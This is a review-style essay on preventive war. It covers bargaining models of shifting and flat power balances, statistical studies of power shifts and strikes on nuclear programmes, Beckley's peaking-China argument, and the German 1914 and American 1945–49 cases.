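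If A cannot see whether B is arming, neither state can settle on one course. A would hold off if it were sure that B would not arm, but B would then do better to arm. A would attack if it were sure that B would arm, but B would then do better not to have paid for a programme. The only stable outcome, in which neither can do better by changing its behaviour, is for B to arm with a probability of one in twenty and A to attack with a probability of one half. Nineteen out of twenty of the resulting wars are against a state that is not arming.

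Fairly modest intelligence changes the result. Suppose A detects a real programme with some probability, never raises a false alarm, and attacks only when it detects one. B then has no reason to arm if the chance of detection is at least 48%. Cheaper programmes need much closer monitoring because B risks less by trying. If the programme costs only 0.2, the required chance of detection is 86%.

Bas and Coe point out a limit of the approach in an earlier version of Debs and Monteiro's model. In that version, the state gets only one attempt at the technology, so secrecy has no value once its rival knows the attempt is under way. In Bas and Coe's own model, the rival knows about the programme but not how close it is to success. The difference matters for policy because proof that a state has a programme does little to show how soon it will succeed. Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the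 American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

### A flat stretch in a long decline

Krainin's finding about slow but persistent shifts is another problem for anyone who judges a plateau by its record. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning was set to fall from 0.8 to 0.3 in five equal steps. War destroyed a tenth of the benefits, and each state valued the next round at 90% of the current one. A attacked at the start because of the whole expected decline, which a pause does not cancel.

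Suppose A's chance of winning stays at 0.8 for ten rounds before the same five steps, and both states know this. During the flat rounds, A can take 0.82 of the stake in peace, because B could expect only 0.18 per round by fighting. An immediate war is worth 7.2 to A. If A waits one round and then attacks, it gets 0.82 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 7.3, slightly more. A therefore waits in each of the first nine rounds.

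In the tenth round A's calculation changes, because its odds will be worse in the next round. If A keeps the peace from then on, it can get about 6.3. If it waits until its chance of winning falls to 0.7 and then attacks, it can get about 6.7. Attacking now is still worth 7.2, so A attacks. A has benefited from the peace, and its odds have not changed in ten rounds, so a historian with only the figures for relative power would find no shift to explain the war.

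The plateau matters here because it provides nine rounds of peace during which something might prevent the decline. But its value depends on why the rival has stopped gaining. The preventive motive disappears if the cause is permanent, but if it is temporary, such as a recession or a component shortage, a far-sighted government facing that rival will treat the flat years as part of the decline.

### When an armed peace costs more than war

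The cost of deterrence, which the two-round calculation leaves out, can cause war without any expected shift in power.

Take two equal states that each produce 0.5 per round. Each has to spend 0.1 on its armed forces to deter the other, which leaves it 0.4 to consume. With δ at 0.9, this armed peace is worth 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.0 to each. Now suppose that A attacks. It consumes 0.4 during the round of fighting. After that it has an even chance of controlling both economies, less the 15% of their output that the war has destroyed, and no longer needs an army. The war is worth:

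0.4 + 9 × 0.5 × 0.85 = 4.225

A prefers war, even though its chance of winning is only one half and neither state expects the balance to change. Both states would be better off if they disarmed, since each could then consume 0.5 per round, worth 5.0 in total. But each would have to trust the other not to rearm and attack, so Powell counts this as a commitment problem too, though a different kind from the one that shifting power creates.

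For very patient states, at least one side prefers war if it would destroy a smaller share of output than the two sides together spend on deterrence, as in the example, where the shares are 15% and 20%. A further term makes war more likely, because a state preparing an attack can choose its forces for that purpose while its rival is still armed for peace. Without that advantage, the condition is hard to meet. If the rivals spend 4% of their output on deterrence, neither prefers war unless it would destroy less than 4% of output. The condition is easier to meet if the damage is temporary. If A bears the cost of war once and its output then recovers fully, war in the example above gives A an average of 0.5 per round across victory and defeat, instead of 0.4. That gain is worth 0.9 in total if δ is 0.9 but only 0.4 if δ is 0.8, so a war costing A 0.6 would appeal only to the more patient government.

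Powell's historical example is a 1953 letter from President Dwight Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union. But he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship, and that the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best available moment.

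A new technology can make deterrence more expensive without changing who would win a war. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and relatively cheap. They do worst in between, where they can still deter each other but only by arming heavily. Two rivals whose weapons move them into this middle range could remain exactly equal but have to spend much more to keep the peace.

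Coe generalises the point under the name "costly peace", which covers the costs of imposing sanctions and extracting tribute as well as arming. If these burdens are heavy enough, both sides can expect to be better off fighting. He uses the cost of arming to explain the Iraq War and the cost of tribute to explain the American War of Independence. In his view, arms races, sanctions and proxy conflicts are partial substitutes for war, and states choose war when it is the most cost-effective option. By this reasoning, a government that has successfully contained a rival for years could still attack it because containment has become too expensive.

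### Surprise attacks between equals

A flat balance also leaves the advantage of striking first in place. In Powell's version, f is the amount by which a state's chance of winning rises if it attacks and falls if its rival does, so a state that lets its rival move first suffers a sudden shift of 2f. If the states are patient, bargaining is sure to fail when:

2f × (1 − d) > d

This is the same as the condition for preventive war after a single shift, with 2f in place of Δ. If war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, a gap of about 11 percentage points between attacking and defending is enough to meet the condition.

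Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, argue that even a large and rapid shift in power is not sufficient for war. They object that models that treat war as a single lottery cannot explain how fighting solves a commitment problem, except by eliminating one of the states. By their count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory. Their own model treats war as a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each. A state that attacks while the other is not fighting runs no risk of collapse in that battle, so a surprise attack has an advantage.

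A state could deter a surprise attack by threatening a war so long that the attacker would regret it. But after the first battle both sides would rather settle than go on, so the threat is hard to believe. An attacker that expects a short war has less to fear from starting one. As the fighting uses up resources, there is less to win by continuing, and the states can eventually make threats credible enough to support a peace. In this account, war happens because the victim cannot commit itself to a long and destructive response. Rivals with a stable balance would still be at risk if a new weapon made surprise attacks more effective, unless the victim could be relied on to keep fighting.

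### Leaders who gain from war

In all these calculations, a state is a single actor. Powell also considers a state with two factions, where the one in power decides whether to fight. This ruling faction can keep most of what the state has but must give the other faction a share to prevent a coup or civil war. If victory would strengthen its hold on power, the ruling faction may reject a settlement that would be better for the country.

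Suppose the state would win a war with probability 0.8, war destroys a tenth of the stake, and the faction out of power receives a fifth of whatever the state has. The ruling faction has a 50% chance of keeping office if it makes peace and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. Even if the rival conceded the entire stake, peace would be worth 0.50 to the ruling faction, while war is worth about 0.53, so no foreign concession can satisfy it. With the other numbers unchanged, the ruling faction and the rival state can both prefer a settlement to war only if victory would raise the faction's chance of keeping office to no more than about 62%. The shift in power that causes this war is between the two factions at home, so no one could detect it by measuring the rival state.

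### Bargaining over the sources of power

One objection to the models of expected shifts is that a rising state may be able to limit its own future strength, as Fearon noted. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) builds such limits into a two-round model. In each round, the states divide both the stake and the military resources that will determine the odds in the next round. He proves that under these conditions they never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. A transfer of weapons or territory now changes what the rising state can demand later, so the other state does not have to rely on its promises.

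In the original two-round example, A attacked because it expected its chance of winning to fall from 0.8 to 0.3, but it would have accepted a fall to 0.45. B can therefore keep the peace by giving up enough of its future capability to leave A's chance at 0.45, and B still grows stronger. A then gets up to 1.55, compared with 1.5 from war, and B gets 0.45, compared with 0.3.

Chadefaux gives many examples of such bargains. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of France's navy to two thirds of the size of Britain's, to avoid provoking a preventive attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. States have also reduced the advantage of surprise by withdrawing troops from a border, as India and Pakistan did in 2002. Chadefaux suspects that there are many more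 cases, because a state that expects its growth to alarm others may quietly hold back, leaving no negotiation for historians to find.

A plateau that rivals have agreed on, or that one side maintains by restraint, lasts only as long as the agreement or restraint behind it. His proof also assumes that both states know everything relevant and can adjust their capabilities as finely as they like. He sets out several conditions under which the bargain fails.

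Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, cannot be divided, so a state may be unable to offer a concession large enough to satisfy its rival without becoming vulnerable itself. Knowledge, training and experience are also hard to hand over. Chadefaux considers this less serious than it looks, because such assets are useful mainly in combination with material ones, which a state can limit. For example, a government could surrender the factories where its engineers apply their knowledge.

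A source of power may also be valuable in itself. A country can give up warships with little loss of comfort, but giving up economic growth makes its people poorer, and he doubts that China would slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours. When power is valuable in this way, a bargain can fail if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining state. The declining state wants large concessions now to protect its later position, and the impatient rising state is unwilling to make them.

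If B disarms to reassure C, it also becomes weaker against A, and the resulting loss may be worse than a war with C. Domestic politics can also make arms limits hard to accept. In 1930 an attacker tried to assassinate Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a naval agreement that the army and many right-wing politicians regarded as treason. A government that accepts limits also cannot guarantee that its successors will keep to them.

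Bas and Coe also argue that, where a breakout is possible, an agreement not to acquire a technology works only if each side can monitor the other well enough to catch cheating. In the cases they study, monitoring was too poor. Compensating the threatened state with territory or other resources does not solve the problem either. It changes the starting balance, but the new technology would still shift that balance when it arrived, so the threatened state would soon demand more. For a technology with very large effects, the compensation needed to keep the peace would threaten the survival of the state providing it.

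## Statistical studies of power shifts, slowdowns and attacks on weapons programmes

The models' thresholds come from invented numbers. To test whether real governments behave as the models predict, researchers take large samples of pairs of states, record how relative power changed in each pair, and count the wars. If fear of decline causes wars, pairs whose relative power is shifting should fight more often than pairs whose relative power is steady.

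### Whether power shifts predict war

The first tests came from power transition theory, which holds that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leading state. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-2* (2020) traces these tests to *The War Ledger* (1980), by A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler. Organski and Kugler measured power by gross national product and compared the strongest states over periods of about twenty years between 1860 and 1975. Wars between these states broke out only in periods when one was overtaking the other, and in only about half of those periods.

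This result gives the most support to the hope that a plateau brings peace, but it comes from very few cases. Even if ten flat periods pass without a war, the risk of war could still be as high as 26% per period at the 95% confidence level. It is also weak evidence about preventive war, because in power transition theory the attacker is usually the rising challenger.

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow doubt that the moment of overtaking matters. A predictable shift should have the same effect whether it takes the rising state to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's capabilities. Both states can see it coming, so the declining one makes concessions along the way, before grievances can build up. In their model, the rising state is more willing to fight if it tolerates risk, gets little from the status quo and expects few losses from war. All three conditions can also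 hold when the two states' relative power is not changing.

Kim and Morrow's statistical analysis showed that a measure of a state's power has to include the support of its allies. Declining states tend to look for allies, so the real transition may come well after the rising state has moved ahead in its own resources. Kim and Morrow also argue that big wars start as small ones that other powers then join, as the First World War grew out of Austria's attack on Serbia. Two great powers could be drawn into a war this way even if the balance between them were stable.

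Neither of these works isolates the preventive motive. Lemke (2003) set out to do so in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* because he knew of no general statistical study of how common or important the motive was. He found that it was often present when wars were fought but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. An invented sample shows how both findings can be true.

| | Rival gaining | Rival not gaining |
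|---|---|---|
| Years of observation, all pairs together | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Wars | 8 | 12 |
| Wars per 1,000 years | 2 | 2 |

There was a rising rival in 40% of these 20 wars, but rising rivals were just as common in the years of peace. A historian who studied only the wars might conclude that decline is a leading cause of war, because case studies of wars leave out the declining states that stayed at peace.

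Taken at face value, Lemke's result means that a plateau makes little difference, since states facing a rising rival were not consistently more likely to fight in the first place. But the result could also reflect poor measurement. Suppose that war breaks out in 2% of the years when leaders fear decline and in 1% of other years, that the two kinds of year are equally common, and that a researcher working from published statistics classifies 70% of each kind correctly. The researcher would find a risk of 1.7% in the years classified as fearful and 1.3% in the rest. Fear that doubles the risk of war would appear to raise it by less than a third, and a difference that small could easily go undetected in a small sample.

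Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, point out that the theory concerns what leaders expect, whereas most data record only the power that states actually had. They therefore built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and converted the forecast into an expected chance of winning a later war. They found that the higher this chance was for one state in a pair, the more likely the other was to start a war against it.

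This finding is the most relevant to plateaus because it distinguishes expected growth in power from past growth. In Bell and Johnson's data, a rival counts as a threat if it is likely to gain power soon, even if it has gained none for ten years, but not if it has risen for ten years and is likely to stop. Their result implies that, other things being equal, a state faces less risk of attack if nobody expects it to grow stronger.

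It is less clear how far the result extends to emerging technology. Forecasting models are based on past patterns, so they will predict steady industrial growth better than the arrival of a new kind of weapon. This is a concern because, in the formal model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), the most dangerous shifts are extreme and unlikely, and these are the hardest to forecast. The article's historical evidence comes from extending Lemke's study to pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992, but it concerns a different prediction of the model, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.

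A plateau can also prevent only the wars that a power shift would have caused. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* classifies the 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997 and estimates that 29% (about 23) were preemptive or preventive. Under different assumptions, the share ranges from 19% to 33%. The rest were revisionist wars, which states fought to change the status quo. By this count, at least two thirds of major wars would have had the same main cause even if no balance of power had ever shifted. The estimate depends on assigning each war one dominant motive, the practice that made Levy wary of treating preventive war as a type. It also includes preemptive attacks, so the share caused by fear of decline is smaller.

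### Which nuclear programmes came under attack

Levy expects a limited shift in power to provoke preventive action mainly when it would take the rival across a threshold, such as acquiring nuclear weapons. Nuclear programmes are therefore a better comparison for emerging technology than economic growth is, because a successful programme would suddenly increase the rival's power.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. They tested what distinguished these cases from pairs of states in which neither considered an attack. Three factors made a programme a more likely target: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state seeking the weapon, and divergent foreign policy interests.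 They found very little support for alternative explanations.

The estimated coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past conflict was clearly associated with a higher risk of attack, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Fox and colleagues (2020) obtained the same figures when they reran the analysis with the original data and code. This shows that the calculation was correct, but it adds no cases to the small number in the original analysis.

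None of the three factors measures a trend in power, but the sample cannot show that only hostility matters, because every programme in it threatened a shift in power. It does show that the prospect of a shift is not enough to prompt an attack. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann gives the example of Britain, whose first atomic bomb changed the distribution of military power in the early 1950s. An American attack to delay it was unthinkable because the two states were allies. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, which had fought against it in 1948 and 1973, but did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although Israel and Algeria were far from friendly. Fuhrmann attributes the restraint partly to the absence of a major war between them.

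Some cases fit the pattern less well. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant, although it had no history of war with South Africa comparable to Israel's with Iraq. The finding about autocracy also depends on whether one counts attacks that were only planned or considered. All the strikes that Fuhrmann lists against states without nuclear weapons hit non-democracies, but Egypt planned an attack on Israel's main nuclear facility in 1967 and Pakistan considered attacking Indian installations in 1984.

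Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in non-nuclear states, mostly during wars that had started for other reasons. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway because they were already fighting Germany, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an Iranian power plant during the Iran-Iraq War. Such an attack shows that a state wanted to stop a programme, but gives little evidence of whether the programme would have led it to start a war. Only a handful of attacks have happened outside such wars, including Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

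Counting attacks that governments only considered makes the sample larger but can hide why they did not attack. Fuhrmann writes that American officials decided against bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because they judged the military consequences too serious. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute. Researchers who measure serious interest count such cases the same as actual attacks. Their data are therefore better for identifying whom a state regards as a threat than for predicting whether it will attack.

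The sample also leaves out programmes that never began. If the threat of war deters states from arming, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, the most dangerous combinations of hostility and rising power may be missing. The model implies that when preventive war is more effective, attacks more often hit states that are not arming, so a list of strikes is an unreliable guide to which states were about to grow more powerful.

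### When the stalled state attacks

All these studies test whether a state attacks a rival that is gaining on it. Beckley's argument about peaking powers concerns what the rival does when it stops gaining. Beckley applies the logic of preventive war to the rising state, which has a reason to wait while it expects the future to be better than the present and loses that reason when it no longer does.

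Beckley, in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, selected great powers of the past 150 years whose economies grew by at least 3.5% a year for a decade or more, and whose average growth then fell by at least half over another decade. Nearly a dozen cases met this test. None of the states, he writes, quietly accepted slower growth. Most suppressed dissent at home and expanded abroad, though the form of expansion varied a great deal:

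- The United States, slowing in the late nineteenth century, raised tariffs, built a large navy, fought Spain and annexed territory.
- Russia occupied parts of Korea and Manchuria with 170,000 troops around 1900.
- Japan and Germany turned to conquest between the world wars.
- France carried out a dozen military interventions in Africa in the two decades after its postwar boom ended.
- Japan responded to its slowdown in the 1970s mainly by investing abroad, while also acquiring hundreds of advanced combat aircraft, ships and submarines.

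Beckley attributes the pattern to the preceding boom, which leaves citizens expecting rising incomes, leaders more ambitious and rivals alarmed. Domestic reform is slow and threatens powerful interests, so expansion looks like an easier way to find markets and keep the regime popular. He and the historian Hal Brands describe the same sequence in their *Foreign Policy* article "China Is a Declining Power" and develop it in their book *Danger Zone*.

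Two conditions affect how violent the expansion becomes. A slowing power can recover through trade if foreign markets are open, as Japan did in the 1970s, but may try to seize resources if they are closed. States that own or control much of their economy are also more likely to use force, because their leaders want to protect favoured firms. All five state-dominated economies that faced closing markets turned to military coercion or conquest: Imperial Russia, Imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and present-day Russia. However, three of the five governments ruled Russia, so the cases are hardly independent.

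Expansion in these examples was usually not preventive war. Russia in Manchuria and the United States in Cuba moved against weaker opponents. Beckley therefore has better evidence that stalled powers become assertive than that they attack the leading state, as would happen in a war between the United States and China.

His test also measures a state's own growth, not its relative power. In the following example, B starts with 40% of A's output and meets both of his criteria.

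| | Start | After a ten-year boom | After ten more years at half the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's annual growth | – | 2% | 2% |
| B's annual growth | – | 8% | 4% |
| B's output as a share of A's | 40% | 71% | 86% |

B counts as a peaking power in the second decade, although it continues to gain on A. Beckley told Tufts Now that a rising power is a state that is growing economically and advancing militarily much faster than the global average, and B could still fit that definition. A commentary from Tufts University quotes his 2023 article as saying that slumps "may not immediately alter the balance of power". A could still have a reason to fear B's rise, even while B's leaders worried that it was ending. A true plateau would require B's growth to fall to 2%.

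The Russian case shows how the two fears can interact. Beckley lists the trans-Siberian railway among the projects of a slowing Russia. The same railway helped to provoke Japan's attack in 1904, and the slowdown in Russia's economy as a whole did not reassure Japan.

Charles Doran's power cycle theory contains an older and more general version of the argument. *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle* measures each great power's share of the total capability of all the leading states. That share depends on how fast the others grow, and it cannot exceed 100%, so its rise must eventually slow. A state that starts with 10% of the total and grows by 6% a year, while the others together grow by 2%, has a share of 19% after 20 years, 34% after 40, 53% after 60 and 71% after 80. Its gain over each twenty-year period rises from 9 points to 15 and then 19, then falls to 18, although no state's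 growth rate has changed.

Doran thinks the dangerous moments come when the trend in a state's relative power changes, including when its rise begins to slow and when it peaks. Leaders plan as if the recent trend will continue, and at these points that assumption is suddenly wrong. He estimates that Spain's relative power peaked around 1580, and Spain sent the Armada against England in 1588. Germany's peaked in the decade before 1914. Doran counts nine such turning points among the major powers in the two decades after 1885 and reports that tests on the periods before both world wars confirm the link with major war. But when several states each pass through several turning points within a few decades, some will fall shortly before almost any war, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

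### Whether China has peaked, and whether its leaders think so

In *The Dangers of Peak China*, Beckley (2023) considers China a high-risk case because it combines a state-dominated economy with rising foreign protectionism. During its boom, China followed a policy of "peaceful rise". In the 2010s its growth rate fell by more than half and, Beckley writes, its productivity growth turned negative. Over the same period it tripled direct investment abroad, built warships faster than any country since the Second World War and used ship-ramming and aerial intercepts much more often. This comparison of one country before and after its slowdown is stronger evidence than a list of slowing powers, because China's geography and ruling party stayed the same.

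Two explanations for China's expansion remain open. China became much richer and better armed between 2000 and 2020, so it could pursue policies that had been beyond its reach. Growing anxiety would also lead it to build more warships and run more patrols. Beckley tries to separate the two explanations using Chinese government documents and statements by the country's elite, and he concludes that economic troubles drove the expansion at least in part.

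Critics also dispute the history. Responsible Statecraft's *What if China is not rising, making it more dangerous?* (2022) welcomes the attention to a plateau but objects to how *Danger Zone* uses Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. Brands and Beckley treat fear of relative decline as the established cause of both wars, when it is one of many explanations scholars have offered. If another explanation is right, the two wars are weak evidence of what a slowing China will do. German records, which a later section examines, support the fear-of-decline explanation more than this objection allows, but two wars are too few to establish a general rule.

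Case selection is a further weakness. In *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, Hanania (2021) criticises Allison's rival theory, that war tends to follow when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, for unclear definitions, omitted variables and biased selection of cases. Beckley also rejects Allison's theory, and his numerical rule for choosing cases is clearer than most. But a sample of states that slowed down cannot show whether slowing down makes expansion more likely. If all eleven slowing powers expanded, but so did ten of eleven powers that kept booming, the slowdown would explain very little. This is a real possibility because the definition of expansion is broad enough to include both Japan's foreign investment in the 1970s and its conquests in the 1930s.

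China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* accepts that the Chinese economy is sputtering and that other states are banding together against China's military growth, but objects that China's leaders explicitly reject the idea that their best days are over. They expect their influence to widen as American dominance fades. If they mean it, Beckley's own reasoning implies that China will be patient, because he argues that a confident China could expand slowly and back down in crises.

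A government's public optimism proves little, since it is unlikely to announce that its power has peaked. Beckley points to internal speeches in which Xi Jinping warned party members of a possible Soviet-style collapse. Those warnings are better evidence of anxiety, but they concern the regime's survival at home. A leader can fear unrest and still expect the armed forces to be stronger in ten years. If the Lowy index is right that China's overall power levelled off while the American military lead continued to shrink, that expectation would be reasonable, and a leader who held it would have a reason to wait.

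The established power can also influence how a slowing rival sees its future. Beckley associates violent expansion with two conditions, one of which is the closing of markets, and in China's case the United States and its allies control many of them. He recommends targeted restrictions on key technologies but warns against a full technological embargo, which could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

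### Plateaus in hindsight

Beckley's rule identifies a slowdown only after a decade of lower growth. Leaders must decide during that decade, without knowing whether they face a short recession or the end of their rise. Agee (2025), who thinks China may be at or near its peak, notes that peaks are easier to see afterwards. Doran argues from research on business cycles that nobody can predict a turning point, although governments soon learn that one has passed. A researcher who labels a year as the peak is therefore using information that no government had in that year.

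Hindsight can also make plateaus look safer than they are. Suppose 20 pairs of rivals have had a flat balance for three years, and four of them go to war within the next seven. A researcher who defines a plateau as ten flat years will exclude those four, because war disrupts output and armies and the balance no longer looks flat. The remaining 16 pairs all stayed at peace, even though one in five of the original 20 fought. To avoid this error, a study must classify each pair by what was known at the start and then follow it forward.

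Bell and Johnson's forecasts come closest to measuring leaders' expectations, but they estimate what a well-informed observer would have expected, which may differ. Germany's leaders in 1914 overestimated Russia's growth, so even a perfect forecast of Russian power would have understated the growth they feared and revealed little about why they wanted war.

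## Great powers that weighed war before the balance turned

Leaders' letters, minutes and diaries show what they expected to happen, which no index of power can measure. In two well-documented cases, leaders expected to lose an advantage but chose differently. German leaders went to war in 1914, when they expected to lose their strong position within about three years. American leaders after 1945 kept the peace, although they expected to lose their nuclear advantage. The American rivalry with the Soviet Union then settled into a long period of rough parity, so it also shows what happened to preventive thinking once the balance stopped shifting.

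### Germany's forecast for 1917

In the summer of 1914 Russia adopted an army reform called the Great Programme, due for completion in 1917. It would enlarge the peacetime army by nearly 500,000 men, or about 40%. France was also lending Russia money for railways that would carry troops to the German border faster. These railways threatened the German war plan, which was to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east. The plan could work only if Russia was slow to assemble its forces.

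In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, spoke with the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, about Russia's growing strength. As Jagow later recalled, Moltke said that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he did not know how Germany could cope after that, but that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies. Moltke therefore asked Jagow to aim his policy at bringing about an early war, and Jagow refused.

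Jagow wrote this account after the outcome was known, so a letter he sent to the German ambassador in London on 18 July 1914 is better evidence. He wrote that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany with the number of its soldiers, while Germany's alliance grew weaker. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk a fight if one presented itself.

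The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, shared the fear. His aide Kurt Riezler noted in his diary for 7 July that Bethmann saw Russia growing and weighing on Germany like a nightmare. Historians have asked whether Riezler rewrote the entries for that month, but later in the war Bethmann himself told the liberal politician Conrad Haussmann that it had in a sense been a preventive war. He said the generals had thought they could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

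Germany was in a strong position in June 1914, and its leaders thought so too. An army law of 1913 had added about 136,000 men, the largest peacetime increase in the empire's history, and German factories made more steel than those of Britain, France and Russia combined. The leaders were worried about an army that Russia had planned but mostly not yet built.

The German army and navy also faced different trends. In December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II met his senior military and naval advisers during a crisis in the Balkans. Moltke wanted war, and the sooner the better. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz asked to wait a year and a half, because the navy was still widening the Kiel Canal for its largest battleships and building a submarine harbour on Heligoland. Moltke objected that the army's position would only get worse. The meeting ended without a decision for war. By the summer of 1914 the enlarged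 canal was open, so the navy's main reason for waiting had weakened just as the army's deadline approached.

### Decline from a peak

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland builds a general theory on cases like this one. He argues that the states that start major wars are usually dominant military powers that expect a deep and unavoidable decline. He reasons that a rising state is better off waiting and a weak state cannot expect to win.

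Copeland separates three kinds of power. Military power is what a state can fight with today, economic power is its current output, and potential power includes the population, territory and raw materials it could later turn into output and arms. A state is most dangerous when it leads in military power but trails in the other two, especially potential power, because it then has little hope of keeping its lead by building more arms. Germany was well ahead of Russia in industry in 1914, but Russia had about two and a half times as many people and far more land, so Germany could not expect to match Russia once Russia industrialised.

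The number of great powers also matters in the theory. When there are several, a state will risk a major war only if it is clearly stronger than each of the others, because it may have to fight more than one of them and bystanders may gain from its losses. When there are only two, a declining state may attack even if the two are equally strong.

Copeland's account differs from Beckley's, since the German economy was still growing quickly in 1914. Germany's leaders expected their position relative to Russia to decline. If Copeland is right, a pause in Russian rearmament would have delayed that decline but done little to prevent it, because Russia would still have had the people and resources behind the rearmament. German leaders would have needed a reason to think that Russia could not use them.

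He argues that Bethmann wanted a major war and steered the July crisis so that Russia would appear to have started it, which goes further than the theory requires. As Levy notes, German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. That choice fits poorly with preemption, since a government that feared an imminent attack would have been reluctant to give its enemy a head start. But it does not prove that Bethmann wanted war from the beginning. A government that still hoped for a diplomatic victory would also have wanted Russia blamed if diplomacy failed, partly to win over the Social Democrats at home and keep Britain out of the war.

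### Other readings of July 1914

Many historians think Bethmann took a calculated risk. On this view, he backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia hoping that Russia would stay out and that its alliance with France would split. If Russia fought, he preferred war in 1914 to war later. Fear of decline would then explain why he accepted such a dangerous gamble, but not why the crisis arose or why he would have welcomed success without war.

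Fritz Fischer, whose *Germany's Aims in the First World War* started a long controversy in the 1960s, put more weight on ambition, arguing that German leaders accepted the risk of a general war in pursuit of European dominance and world power. His best-known document is the list of war aims Bethmann approved in September 1914, which included annexations and a German-led economic bloc. The list dates from after the war began, so it is weaker evidence of why Germany went to war. Other historians stress domestic politics. The Social Democrats had become the largest party in parliament in 1912, and some conservatives hoped that a victorious war would strengthen the monarchy.

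Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility for the First World War across several governments. Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and Russian leaders decided to support Serbia knowing that this could mean a European war. Neither decision depended on how large the Russian army would be in 1917.

Germany's restraint in 1905 is the hardest fact to reconcile with the preventive explanation. Russia had just lost a war with Japan and was in revolution, so it could have done little to help France, and anyone could foresee that it would eventually recover. Germany was in a crisis with France over Morocco and would never again have such good odds, yet it did not attack. A defender of the explanation can reply that German leaders did not yet know how quickly Russia would recover or how much France would pay towards it. This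 is plausible, but it makes the motive depend on a specific forecast of when Russia would recover rather than on a general awareness of decline.

Instead of going to war in 1914, Germany could also have slowed its relative decline by paying for a larger army. It spent a smaller share of its national income on defence than France or Russia did, as Niall Ferguson points out in *The Pity of War* (1998). The constitution limited the central government's power to tax, and conservatives resisted new taxes on property, so part of what Moltke presented as a military deadline was a domestic political problem.

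What Moltke, Jagow and Bethmann wrote and said is still strong evidence of a preventive motive. If Russia had cancelled the Great Programme and the railways in the spring of 1914, Moltke would have lost his main argument for an early war and Bethmann much of his reason to gamble. But Austria-Hungary would have had the same quarrel with Serbia in July.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs. In that simple sense the balance did not change, but American officials knew the monopoly would end. In January 1947 General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, told the National War College that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could then attack by surprise.

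*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how this expectation led some officers to redefine defence. In a 1947 report on the bombing of Japan, General Orvil Anderson argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force meant for America's eventual destruction, so destroying that force before it could be used would be defensive. That year, a board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended revising the traditional idea of aggression to allow offensive action before an enemy could do serious damage.

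The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider the change. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs when they sent the board's report to the White House, and acknowledged that the decision was political. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal was more cautious. His covering letter described the proposed action as atomic "retaliation", although its purpose would have been to prevent an attack. President Harry Truman, who wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace, did not adopt the policy.

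Gentile uses "preventive war" broadly, to mean an attack on an enemy that appears to threaten a strategic air attack. His definition includes both a war to stop the Soviet Union from ever building a large atomic force and a strike on bombers preparing to take off, which would be preemptive. The Bikini board's wording fits either. Anderson's argument is clearly preventive, because the force he wanted to destroy might be years from use. Gentile's evidence therefore shows how widely officers believed in striking first, but counting them all as supporters of preventive war overstates how many wanted war before the balance changed.

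American war plans gave little reason to expect an easy victory. Pincher, a plan drafted in 1946, began with an atomic air offensive but still included a ground invasion of the Soviet Union. In 1949 a committee headed by General Hubert Harmon concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might even unite it behind the government.

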